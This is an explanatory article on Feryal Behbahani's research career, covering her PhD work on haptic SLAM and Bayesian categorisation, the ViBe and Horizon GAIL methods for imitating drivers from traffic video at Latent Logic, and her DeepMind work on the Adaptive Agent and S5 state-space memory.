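# Feryal Behbahani: a research career from Imperial College London to Google DeepMind

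## Who is Feryal Behbahani, and what did she study at Imperial College London?

Feryal Behbahani is a machine-learning researcher whose work moved from human perception to artificial agents. For her doctorate at Imperial College London, she studied how people recognise objects by sight and touch. She later led the learning team at Latent Logic, an Oxford startup that extracted human behaviour from traffic video, and then joined DeepMind, the London laboratory now called Google DeepMind. Her papers there deal largely with agents that adapt to new tasks and language models that improve themselves. In 2024 she co-wrote a position paper on open-ended AI with seven others.

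Behbahani earned an MSc in Artificial Intelligence with distinction at Imperial and a PhD from its Department of Computing, according to the speaker biography for her talk *Learning from Demonstration*. The biography, on the website of Oxford's computer science department, is the fullest account of her early career. It also says that she held a postdoctoral position and co-founded a technology consultancy, and that in both roles she built machine-learning systems for applications including robotics and videogames.

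The biography has no years in it, so these dates come from her publications. *Feryal M. P. Behbahani*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists a first conference paper in 2015 and her doctoral thesis in 2016. Her next papers are from 2018, so the postdoctoral work and the consultancy probably fell at least partly between 2016 and 2018. One of those papers is about agents in Malmö, a research platform based on the game Minecraft, and the other is Latent Logic's work on video. From 2019 she published with Nando de Freitas and other DeepMind researchers, which suggests that she joined around then, though the exact date is unconfirmed.

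Behbahani's present job title is unclear. Her profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, listed Google as her organisation in June 2026 but gave no position. This is weak evidence that she still works there, since users maintain their own profiles and may not update them, but there is no known report that she has left. The last title with first-hand support comes from the Oxford biography, from about 2018 or 2019, which describes her as a research scientist leading the learning team at Latent Logic.

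### Some terms from her later work

Most of her work since Imperial has been in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system, called an agent, might be a game-playing program or the controller of a robot arm. It observes an environment and acts in it over many steps, and a number called the reward measures how well it is doing. The agent chooses each action using a policy, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A robot arm learning to stack cups, for example, might get a reward of 1 whenever a cup lands on the stack and 0 otherwise. It mostly fails at first, but each success makes the actions that led to it slightly more likely.

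In her Oxford talk, Behbahani pointed out that for many problems it is impractical to hand-code either the behaviour or a reward for it. Stacking a cup is easy to score, for example, but passing one to someone in a natural way is much harder to put into a formula. Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, avoids this difficulty by training the policy to reproduce recorded behaviour, which also means the agent doesn't have to start from scratch. But good recordings are hard to get outside controlled settings, and she took up this problem at Latent Logic.

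A foundation model is a large model that developers train on a wide range of data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

### The thesis: does the brain categorise like a Bayesian?

Behbahani's doctorate was about perception, particularly how the brain identifies things from unreliable evidence. Her thesis is titled *Reverse-engineering the visual and haptic perceptual algorithms in the brain* ("haptic" refers to active touch). Her summary of it, *Reverse-Engineering Human Visual and Haptic Perceptual Algorithms*, starts from Bayesian decision theory. In this theory, an observer assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates those probabilities as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the best expected result. Neuroscientists already used the theory to predict how the brain has to act under uncertainty. Behbahani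 wanted to know whether the brain also categorizes new objects this way, and specifically whether it uses a *generative* strategy.

A generative observer learns what the members of each category tend to look like. Faced with a new item x, it asks how probable such an item would be under each category c, and combines that with how common the category is:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

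The alternative is to learn only the boundary between two categories. The two strategies usually give the same answers, so telling them apart requires a carefully chosen test.

An invented example shows how the two strategies can give different answers. Two kinds of shell are equally common. Kind A averages about 10 cm long with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and kind B averages about 14 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Between those averages, the two kinds are equally likely at about 11.7 cm. An observer who has learned only that cut-off will call any shorter shell an A, including one of 5 cm. A generative observer, who has learned how the lengths of each kind vary, will call the 5 cm shell a B. It is five standard deviations from the average A but only three from the average B, which makes B roughly a thousand times more likely. People's answers about unusual items like this one therefore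 give some evidence of which strategy they use, as well as showing whether they can sort shells.

Behbahani developed a new experimental paradigm to test the generative hypothesis directly, and applied it to several visual categorisation tasks. She reports that the results have implications for existing models of how people learn categories, and proposes using the paradigm in brain-imaging and neurophysiological studies. She does not say in her summary how closely people followed the Bayesian prediction.

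The second half of the thesis is about touch, and is based on the belief that the algorithms behind touch should resemble those of vision. Behbahani published this part with A. Aldo Faisal, an Imperial researcher who works on noise in the nervous system and on neural engineering. Faisal is listed last on both papers, a position that usually goes to the senior member of a group, so he probably supervised the thesis, though this is unconfirmed. Behbahani is listed first on both, which ties her more closely to their content than to that of many later papers, where she is one of a long list of authors.

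### Haptic SLAM

Someone who reaches into a bag can usually tell keys from a phone without looking. Each touch shows that there is a surface at the fingertip, but the brain does not know exactly where the fingertip is, because proprioception, the sense of the position of one's own limbs, is noisy. A contact would help to locate the finger if the object's shape were known, and would add a point to the shape if the finger's position were known, but at the start both are unknown.

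Mobile robots face the same circular problem. A robot in an unfamiliar building needs a map to find its position and needs its position to draw the map. Roboticists call this problem simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, and solve it by estimating both together. *Haptic SLAM for context-aware robotic hand prosthetics* (Mehraban Pour Behbahani, Taunton and colleagues, 2015) applies this approach to a hand touching an object, with the hand in place of the robot and the object in place of the building. The model uses only fingertip contacts, noisy sensor readings and the hand's motor commands.

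In the usual notation for SLAM, let x_t be the pose of the hand at time t, m the shape of the object (the "map"), u_t the motor command and z_t the sensory evidence, here contact and proprioception. The aim is a joint posterior: a probability for every combination of hand pose and object shape, given everything felt so far. Each new touch updates it:

$$p(x_t, m \mid z_{1:t}, u_{1:t}) \propto p(z_t \mid x_t, m) \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, u_t)\, p(x_{t-1}, m \mid z_{1:t-1}, u_{1:t-1})\, dx_{t-1}$$

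From right to left, the formula starts with the belief from the previous moment. The next factor predicts how the motor command moves the hand, allowing for error in the movement. The integral sums over all the places the hand could have come from. The factor in front scores each combination of pose and shape by how well it explains the latest signals from the skin and joints. Because the update needs only the previous belief and the newest evidence, it can run while the hand is still exploring.

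The joint posterior over the hand and the object keeps the link between their errors, which two separate estimates would lose. If the finger is really 3 mm further left than it feels, the surface it has just touched is also 3 mm further left. With the joint posterior, a later touch that corrects one estimate also corrects the other.

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for anything as complicated as a hand. The 2015 paper approximates it with a particle filter, which replaces the smooth distribution with a large collection of concrete guesses, or particles. In the form common in robotics, each particle is one possible history of the hand's movements and the resulting shape. The shape is easy to work out once the movements are fixed, because every contact then has a definite place. The filter repeatedly moves every particle according to the motor command, with a little random error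 added, and weights each one by how well it fits the new evidence. It then draws a new set, in which heavily weighted particles tend to appear several times and poor ones tend to drop out. The probability is high where the particles cluster. They can also form two or three separate clusters, which is useful early on, when a few touches may fit several quite different objects.

### Four touches on a block

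A small example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the cycle. One finger explores a block along a single line. It starts at the near face, which is set as zero, then moves to the far face, back to the near face, and to the far face again. On each trip, proprioception supplies a felt distance with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. To keep the arithmetic short, the filter has 1,000 particles and allows only three widths.

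| Touch | Felt distance | Particles at 5.5 cm | Particles at 6.0 cm | Particles at 6.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (far face) | 6.0 cm | 274 | 452 | 274 |
| Third (near face again) | 5.2 cm | 629 | 345 | 26 |
| Fourth (far face again) | 5.7 cm | 663 | 329 | 8 |

After the second touch, the particles spread out around the felt distance. The third touch narrows down the width the most, because the finger is back on a face it has already met, so the true distance back must equal the true distance out. If the width were 6.5 cm, the return trip would have felt 1.3 cm too short, an error of 2.6 standard deviations, so the weight of those particles falls to about 0.03. A width of 5.5 cm needs an error of only 0.3 cm and keeps a weight of 0.84. Multiplying the old counts by these weights and scaling them back to a total of 1,000 gives the third row of the table.

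One contact has corrected the estimates of both the shape and the hand's past position. The average guess for the width is now 5.7 cm, and the estimate of where the finger was at the second touch has moved from 6.0 cm, based on proprioception, to 5.7 cm.

In the example, the face that the finger has reached is given, but in real exploration the system has to determine whether a contact belongs to a known surface or a new one. A hand also has more than twenty joint angles instead of one distance, and the number of particles needed to cover all their combinations grows very quickly. Contact is also all or nothing, and only a very thin slice of the possible hand poses exactly fits a given contact. Particles scattered at random mostly miss that slice, so an ordinary particle filter can get worse as its contact sensors become more precise. This should be less of a problem for Haptic SLAM on a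 first touch, which just adds a point to the map, than on a return to a surface that is already there.

### What the two papers tested

In the 2015 paper's test, a single finger explored an object, and the model reconstructed the object's shape from the points of contact. Mehraban Pour Behbahani and colleagues give the example of a Rubik's cube. Their summary describes the reconstruction as accurate and the result as a proof of principle, but gives no error figure. The test was modest, because a cube's flat faces and sharp edges make it a relatively easy shape, and using one finger avoids most of the difficulty with joint angles. They call the extension to a full hand with realistic mechanical properties "straightforward". That may be optimistic, although the joints of a human hand tend to move together in habitual patterns, so there is less to estimate than the number of joints suggests.

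They intended the model for artificial hands. Most neuroprosthetic hands, which take commands from the wearer's nervous system, have no information about the shape of what they are holding, and this limits how much they can do for the wearer. A hand with touch sensors and a model of this kind could recognise an object while grasping it and adjust its pose to fit, so the wearer would only have to signal the intention and not control the fingers. In 2015 this was a proposal, and more work would be needed to get from reconstructing a cube to a hand that someone could wear.

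A year later the aim had shifted towards the human hand. Behbahani, Singla–Buxarrais and Faisal (2016), in *Haptic SLAM*, presented the model as an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of noisy information. The model combines proprioception with contacts on the skin and builds the object's shape in coordinates fixed to the object. A mug therefore has the same description wherever it stands and however the hand approaches it, so a classification algorithm can tell objects apart by comparing their shapes alone.

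The 2016 study also used motion-capture data from human subjects. The model predicts the shape of the object under a subject's hand from this data, and the researchers can compare that prediction in real time with the shape the subject identified. The paper was a finalist for best paper at EuroHaptics 2016, according to Behbahani's own page for *Haptic SLAM* (2016).

If people confuse the same objects as the ideal observer, and need about as many touches to tell them apart, then the brain is probably combining its evidence in a nearly optimal way. If they do worse, the gap gives an idea of how much information they lose. Neither result would show that neurons run a particle filter, because many different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Behbahani and her co-authors are careful to offer the model as a framework for studying touch. The claim to have "reverse-engineered" perception comes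 from the title of the thesis.

Robotics groups have continued to work on the same problem using other methods. Basic SLAM assumes that the world stays still, but a light object on a table slides when a finger pushes it. Suresh, Bauza and colleagues (2020), in *Tactile SLAM*, handled this case with a system that alternates between fitting a smooth surface to the contact points and re-estimating where the object has moved, fast enough to keep up with the pushing. They evaluated it on different objects in simulation and on a real robot. Zheng, Jalba and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Framework for Active Tactile Object Recognition, Pose Estimation and Shape*, kept the particle filter but used it to update the joint probability of the object's type and pose at each touch, while also tracking whether the object is new to the system. The system reconstructs the object's shape only if the object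 is new.

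## What did she do at Latent Logic, and how can behaviour be learned from traffic video?

By November 2018, two years after her thesis, Behbahani was leading the learning team at Latent Logic, a company that made simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. Shimon Whiteson, a computer science professor at Oxford, and his colleague João Messias had started it in 2017 to commercialise their research on imitation learning. They worked on robots for care facilities before switching to driving, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo acquires AI-powered simulation startup Latent Logic* (2019).

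Latent Logic's product was a set of virtual drivers, cyclists and pedestrians that customers could use in their own simulators. Road tests are expensive and dangerous, so developers of self-driving cars do much of their training and testing in simulation. But simulation only works if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. For instance, if every other car always gives way, a reckless self-driving car will look safe.

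Behbahani's main published work from this period is Video to Behaviour, or ViBe, a method for learning how people drive from ordinary traffic-camera footage. Behbahani, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018) described it in *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild*, which they presented at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2019. Behbahani is the first of eleven authors, who all list Latent Logic as an affiliation. They include Whiteson, Messias, Kyriacos Shiarlis and Frans Oliehoek, who also worked at Delft University of Technology. The paper does not list individual contributions, but since Behbahani was first author and led the learning team, she was probably most involved in the part on imitation.

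### Why use traffic cameras?

Writing rules for simulated drivers by hand takes a lot of work, and the rules don't carry over well to new places or capture the variety in how people drive. A simple reward, such as one for reaching the exit without crashing, leaves out how much room people give a cyclist or when they start to creep forward at a junction.

Imitation needs recordings of behaviour, and earlier researchers mostly made theirs in laboratories or with special sensors, such as motion capture. Recruiting drivers or fitting sensors to their cars would be expensive and yield limited data. Many cities, however, already film their junctions for other purposes. This footage shows plenty of natural behaviour but comes with no record of anyone's position, speed or actions, so ViBe has to work these out first.

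### From video to trajectories

ViBe begins with Mask R-CNN, an existing neural network that draws a box around each object in an image. The team kept only the boxes for cars, buses, trucks, pedestrians and bicycles.

The next step is to calibrate the camera, which means working out how points in the image correspond to places on the road. Engineers normally do this by holding a checkerboard in front of the lens, but the team had no access to the camera. Instead, they marked the same landmarks in the video and in a Google Maps satellite image, corrected the distortion of the lens, and calculated the camera matrix C from the matching points. In the usual notation, a road user at ground position (X, Y) appears at pixel (u, v) according to

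$$\lambda \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = C \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ h \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A single camera can't measure depth, so a pixel gives only a line of sight. ViBe therefore assumes a fixed height h for each class of object, which leaves three equations with three unknowns: X, Y and the scale λ.

The last step is to link the boxes from frame to frame, so that each car gets one continuous track. A simple tracker links boxes that overlap in successive frames, but it loses a car that passes behind something. ViBe adds two checks. A Kalman filter predicts where the car should be next on the road. Like the particle filter in Haptic SLAM, it estimates position, but it keeps a single best estimate and a margin of error instead of many guesses. A second neural network compares the car's appearance with that of each candidate near the predicted position. The team trained this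 network on short tracks from the simple tracker, so it needed no hand-labelled images. They treated two images from one track as the same object and two images from tracks far apart in time as different objects.

To test the tracking, Behbahani and colleagues labelled 43 trajectories by hand and compared ViBe with the simple overlap tracker and with Deep SORT, a leading tracker at the time. The identity score, which combines precision and recall, measures how consistently a tracker keeps the same label on the same road user.

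| Measure | ViBe | Deep SORT | Overlap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity score | 70.5% | 68.1% | 51.1% |
| Precision | 68.1% | 66.6% | 50.3% |
| Recall | 73.1% | 69.7% | 51.8% |
| Tracks produced (true number: 43) | 97 | 129 | 400 |

ViBe's lead over Deep SORT is small and based on only 43 trajectories. The researchers gave Deep SORT their own appearance network, so they think the difference probably comes from predicting positions in 3D. ViBe still produced more than twice as many tracks as there were road users, which they attribute to single trajectories breaking into pieces. These breaks could affect the learning stage, which uses the end of each track as the driver's goal. A track that broke off halfway round a roundabout would put the goal in the middle of the road, unless the team's filtering removed that track.

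### The simulator

The team rebuilt the scene in Unity, a game engine, using Google Maps as a guide. Their simulator can replay the recorded traffic from any moment and let a learned policy control a car. The policy receives 64 simulated distance-sensor readings from all around the car, along with the car's heading, its distance from its goal and the exit it should take. It outputs a small movement across the ground. The simulator uses a simple linear model of motion, so it doesn't reproduce how a real car steers.

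All the cars share one policy, which each car applies to its own surroundings. A single controller for the whole junction would have to choose among every combination of moves. If ten cars had five possible moves each, there would be almost ten million combinations. Sharing one policy also lets cars enter and leave the junction at any time.

### Behavioural cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which treats driving as a prediction problem. Given a recorded situation s, the policy π should output the action a that the human driver took:

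$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}_E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s), a)\big]$$

Here D_E is the set of recordings, θ stands for the weights of the policy network, and ℓ is a penalty for predicting the wrong action.

This works well in situations like those in the recordings. But a car that drifts slightly off the usual line reaches a situation the recordings cover less well, so its next prediction is a little worse and it drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that standard statistical learning assumes independent examples, whereas in imitation each action affects what the policy observes next.

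Some invented numbers show how quickly this adds up. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step and never recovers after making one. On a 300-step trip, it will spend an average of about 41 steps off course. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.3. Doubling the trip to 600 steps raises the average from 41 to about 149, because the policy has more chances to make a mistake and can spend more steps off course after making one.

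Ross and colleagues proposed an iterative method, usually called DAgger, in which an expert provides the correct action for each new situation the policy reaches. That isn't possible with old traffic footage, because nobody can ask the drivers what they would have done.

Another option is to reward the agent for sticking to a recorded path. Around the same time, another group used this approach to teach simulated characters acrobatics from YouTube videos. It suits a lone acrobat better than a car in traffic, because a car that keeps to its recorded path will hit the car in front if that car brakes earlier than it did in the video.

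### Learning against a discriminator

ViBe builds on generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in a paper of the same name. GAIL trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, called the discriminator, receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the policy and not from a human. The objective is

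$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log D_\phi(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1 - D_\phi(s,a))\big]$$

The first term covers the policy's driving and the second covers the human driving. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights φ to increase the total, so that D is high for the policy's actions and low for human ones. It adjusts the policy's weights θ to decrease the total, so that the discriminator can't distinguish the policy's actions from human ones.

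The discriminator replaces the hand-written reward. For each action, the agent receives −log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action is artificial. This reward is about 0.1 when D is 0.9, 0.7 when D is 0.5, and 2.3 when D is 0.1, so actions that look human receive more. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. Because the agent trains in the simulator, it also gets feedback on situations outside the recordings, which behavioural cloning can't provide.

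Training is hard to start because an untrained agent soon ends up in places where no human driver would be. The discriminator then classifies nearly everything the agent does as artificial, so the reward is close to zero whatever the agent tries and gives little indication of which actions were better.

### A gradually longer horizon

The team's solution, Horizon GAIL, limits how far the agent can stray from human behaviour. Each practice run starts the agent at a random point on a human trajectory and lets it drive for H steps. H starts at 1, so the agent is always within a step of real human behaviour and the discriminator's feedback is informative. H then grows during training.

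With such short runs, an agent might learn only to look human for a step or two. To prevent this, a third network, the critic V, estimates how much reward would have followed if the run had continued. In standard notation, with r for the reward at each step and γ for a discount on later rewards, the agent learns from

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^H V_\psi(s_{t+H})$$

When H is 1, the method is close to behavioural cloning, except that the simulator carries out the action and the critic evaluates the result. With no limit on H, it is ordinary GAIL. The team increased H by one step every 100 rounds of training, reaching 50 by the end of the 5,000 rounds. Adding a step every 50 or 200 rounds made no significant difference, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a carefully tuned schedule.

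### Results from one roundabout

All the data came from one camera above a roundabout in Purmerend, a city in the Netherlands. The vision system extracted around 10,000 car trajectories from 850 minutes of video. The team discarded any with collisions or very high speeds because it considered them tracking errors. Most of them probably were, but the filter would also remove real crashes and real extreme speeding, which a safety test particularly needs to include.

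The researchers compared Horizon GAIL with behavioural cloning, ordinary GAIL and PS-GAIL. The last of these is from Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, and also makes training harder in stages, but by increasing the number of cars under the policy's control. For each method, the team simulated all the cars in four separate stretches of held-out traffic, each 4,000 steps long. They counted collisions and missed exits, and also measured how far the simulated cars' speeds and positions differed from the real ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

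$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

P and Q are the real and simulated distributions, M is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when P and Q are identical.

Horizon GAIL did best overall and had the fewest collisions. Across three random starts, it trained noticeably more steadily than the other two GAIL methods. The comparison was reasonably fair to those methods, since the team tuned each one separately and used its best round of training, which helps a method whose performance varies a lot between rounds.

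Behavioural cloning scored well compared with ordinary GAIL and PS-GAIL, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of data. But in a top-down view, its cars soon left any plausible path. The divergence scores compare distributions pooled over many cars, which can look about right even when individual cars go badly wrong, so readers also need the collision counts and plotted paths.

The test data came from the same roundabout as the training data, though at different times, so the results don't show whether a policy would work anywhere else. This policy would need changes to work at another junction, because one of its inputs is a choice among this roundabout's exits. It also controlled only cars. Pedestrians and cyclists replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react when a car did something new. The team's claim to learn "purely from videos" slightly overstates the method,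 since ViBe also needed satellite images, a reconstruction of the scene and a detector trained on other people's labelled images.

### What Behbahani saw as unsolved

Latent Logic claimed on its website that "our virtual humans are completely realistic", as quoted by Crowe (2019) in *Waymo buys Latent Logic for simulation of human behavior*. Behbahani was more cautious in her Oxford talk on 26 November 2018. She said that error-free policies are "virtually impossible to learn from demonstrations alone", and that the obvious fixes have drawbacks. Overriding a dangerous action may disrupt a policy that relies on a memory of its past, and adding a hand-written penalty for leaving the road may make the driving less human.

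She also raised the problem of differences between drivers. If half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that learns the average will drive straight into it. She suggested grouping similar trajectories and learning a separate model for each group, or giving the policy extra information about which style to follow. Imitating from a third-person view was another open problem, and methods for converting recordings to the learner's viewpoint still needed work on real-world data.

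Simulating the other road users was harder still. Recorded traffic is realistic but doesn't respond to the agent, and simulating traffic that responds requires a good model of human driving, which is what the researchers were trying to learn. Training all the agents together avoids this circularity, but then each one has to learn while the others keep changing. For evaluation, Behbahani warned against judging by eye or picking the best examples, and recommended practical measures such as how often cars collide.

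### The sale to Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced on 12 December 2019 that it was buying Latent Logic for an undisclosed price. Whiteson, Messias and the chief executive, Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes, joined Waymo with key members of the technical team (University of Oxford, *Waymo acquires Latent Logic to accelerate progress towards safe, driverless vehicles*). They stayed in Oxford, which became Waymo's first engineering hub in Europe. Waymo later announced a commercial robotaxi service in London for 2026 (S&P Global AftermarketInsight, *Waymo to launch commercial robo-taxi service in London by 2026*).

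Behbahani had apparently left by the time of the sale. *Modular Meta-Learning with Shrinkage* (Chen, Friesen and colleagues, 2019), which came out in September 2019, three months before the sale, lists her at DeepMind in London. She therefore seems not to have joined DeepMind through the acquisition, although Alphabet owned both DeepMind and Waymo. She probably changed jobs in the ten months after her Oxford talk.

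## What did she work on when she joined DeepMind?

From 2019 to 2023 Behbahani worked mainly on reinforcement learning agents, and increasingly on agents that can learn an unfamiliar task within minutes. Her first DeepMind paper, with Chen and colleagues, was already about adaptation. It describes a way for a network to learn which of its parts to change for a new task, and they used this to teach speech synthesisers new voices from little data. *Acme* (Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues, 2020) introduced a software library for building agents from components that work on one machine or many. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied MuZero, an agent that searches through imagined moves. They found that planning helps most during training and doesn't by itself let an agent cope with new situations. *Discovering Policies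 with DOMiNO* (2022) describes a method for finding several distinct policies that all do nearly as well as the best one, such as different gaits for a simulated walker.

Behbahani is in the middle of the author list on all four papers, so her share of the work is unclear. Her role is easier to identify in three papers from 2023.

### An agent that adapts without retraining

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. Its 27 authors are listed alphabetically, but a contribution statement credits Behbahani with research vision, team leadership, agent research and paper writing. Only Edward Hughes shares the first two credits with her.

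A neural network usually learns something new by changing its weights, which takes a lot of data. AdA's weights stay fixed after training. When it is given a new task, it keeps a record in memory of what happens and uses that record to choose better actions. This is called in-context learning. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its characteristic sign is that performance improves as experience of the task builds up in memory.

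The team trained this ability with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets better at learning new tasks by practising on many others. In each training episode, AdA had one to six attempts, or trials, at a single task. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every trial, but AdA kept its memory, so it could use what it discovered in the first trial to earn more reward in the second. Its memory was cleared only when the episode ended and a new task began.

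### Twenty-five billion tasks

This kind of training needs a huge supply of tasks that an agent can't solve by habit. The team generated them in XLand 2.0, a 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and usually some "production rules" for how objects react. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might replace them. The generator can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. It also adds dead ends, which use up objects the agent needs and may make the task impossible until the next trial.

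In one test task, for instance, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates it from the right pair of objects, and another destroys the ingredients. In its first trial or two, AdA typically tried combinations until it found the solution or reached a dead end. In later trials it went to the right objects more directly.

XLand 2.0 allows more than 10^40 different tasks. The main training pool held 25 billion, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Most were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn much from at any given moment, so the team used a method called prioritised level replay to choose among them. It scores each task by how wrong the agent's predictions are:

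$$\delta_t = \left| r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t \right|$$

As in Horizon GAIL, r is the reward, γ the discount and V the estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose AdA estimates that it will get 5 more points, then receives 1 and estimates another 7. With γ at 0.99, the error is 2.93, so AdA has something to learn. The error is close to zero both on a task AdA has mastered and on a hopeless one, where it estimates no reward and receives none.

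The method keeps an archive of the 1,000 highest-scoring tasks and replaces the lowest when a new task scores higher. It uses errors from the last trial only, because errors in earlier trials may come from exploration. AdA did much better with this curriculum than with tasks drawn at random. The chosen tasks also became more complex during training, although the method does not explicitly favour complexity.

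### Memory and a smaller teacher

AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to directly access separate moments in its stored history. A recurrent network, the older alternative, has to compress that history into a memory of fixed size. In the team's comparison, a plain recurrent network couldn't adapt to these tasks, but adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance.

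Large transformers were hard to train from scratch. One with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million after the same amount of training. The team solved this with distillation, in which a new network learns partly by copying one already trained. They trained the small agent first, then had the large agent also learn to match its action probabilities for the first 4 billion steps. The large agent then clearly outperformed the small one. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the total experience was equal. The researchers suspect that early training leaves a network with poor internal representations, which a new student avoids.

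The single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters in total and trained for 100 billion steps. With the teacher, this took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

### The comparison with people

The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks it hadn't trained on. The agent improved with more trials on over 80% of them. To compare it with people, the team designed 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players. Each player completed 23 practice tasks and then attempted every test task once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 human results for each combination of task and number of trials.

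Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the human players, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. The players could solve some tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to push two others together. Such situations were extremely rare in AdA's training. AdA could solve a delicate object-handling task that the players couldn't, probably because the controls were difficult. Players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a better comparison than the absolute scores.

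"Human-timescale" describes only how quickly AdA adapts after training. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of play at 7.5 steps a second. The human players had 23 practice tasks, but they also had a lifetime's experience of handling objects.

The researchers describe AdA's early behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration". But it scored the same in its first trial whether it had one trial or eight, so it apparently didn't take more risks early when it had more chances to benefit. The researchers say this may be the best strategy for these tasks, or a limitation of the training, which rewarded success in every trial. AdA also stopped improving after about 13 trials. A version with a longer memory, trained on up to 24 trials, kept adapting for over half an hour.

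Larger versions of AdA did better after the same number of training steps, but each step took more computation. For a fixed amount of total computation, a model with 141 million parameters did best. The 2023 team reported that AdA was still improving when training ended. Behbahani and seven co-authors were later less optimistic about its prospects. They wrote in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) that the novelty of its behaviour starts to level off after about a month, because the task space and the size of the network are limited.

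### A faster memory

A transformer becomes slower as its history gets longer. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where the agent has to run its network at every step to collect its own training data. A recurrent network takes the same time for each step, but it is slow to train because it must process the steps in order.

Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) tried a third kind of memory in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Chris Lu, an Oxford researcher, did the work as an intern at DeepMind. Behbahani is the last of seven authors, which suggests a senior role, but the paper has no contribution statement.

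The model, called S5, updates its memory with a linear rule:

$$x_n = \bar{A}x_{n-1} + \bar{B}u_n, \qquad y_n = \bar{C}x_n + \bar{D}u_n$$

At step n, u is the input, x is the memory and y is the output. Training sets the four matrices. Because the rule is linear, any two successive updates combine into a single update of the same form. A computer can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then keep joining the results in pairs. With enough processors, a sequence of 1,000 steps takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,000.

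Reinforcement learning systems usually collect data in chunks of fixed length, and one chunk may contain the end of one episode and the start of another. If the memory carries over, the agent will apply what it learned about the old task to the new one. A recurrent network can clear its memory when a new episode starts. S5 doesn't go through the steps in order during training, so it needs another way to clear its memory.

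Lu and colleagues attached a flag d to each step, with a value of 1 where a new episode starts and 0 elsewhere. Writing b for the input term, the new rule for combining two pieces of the sequence is

$$(A_1,b_1,d_1)\oplus(A_2,b_2,d_2)=\begin{cases}(A_2A_1,\;A_2b_1+b_2,\;d_1) & \text{if } d_2=0\\ (A_2,\;b_2,\;d_2) & \text{if } d_2=1\end{cases}$$

If the later piece contains a reset, the rule discards the earlier piece.

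In a small example with single numbers in place of matrices, A is 0.5, the four inputs are 4, 2, 6 and 8, and a new episode starts at the third step. Steps 1 and 2 combine to give a memory of 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4. At the same time, steps 3 and 4 combine to give 0.5 × 6 + 8 = 11, with the flag set to 1. Because of the flag, the computer drops the first half when it joins the two, so the final memory is 11. Without the reset, the old episode would have raised it to 12. The researchers proved that how the steps are grouped never changes the answer, which is the property that parallel training requires.

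### How well S5 worked

In the first, simple test, the agent saw a cue at the start and had to act on it many steps later. S5 and the transformer both scored perfectly in their median runs, but an LSTM, a common recurrent network, did not. S5 was nearly twice as fast as the LSTM, and its speed advantage over the transformer grew with sequence length. Transformers were too slow, so the team left them out of the remaining experiments. The work therefore doesn't show whether S5 adapts as well as a transformer like AdA's.

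The next comparison used five memory tasks and a GRU, another recurrent network. The last column gives the best result from an earlier study, which used different training code. Higher scores are better.

| Task (hard version) | S5 | GRU | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole, no speed readings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with noise | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Swing up a pendulum, no speed readings | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
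| The same, with noise | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Repeat an earlier observation | 0.91 | −0.46 | 0.19 |

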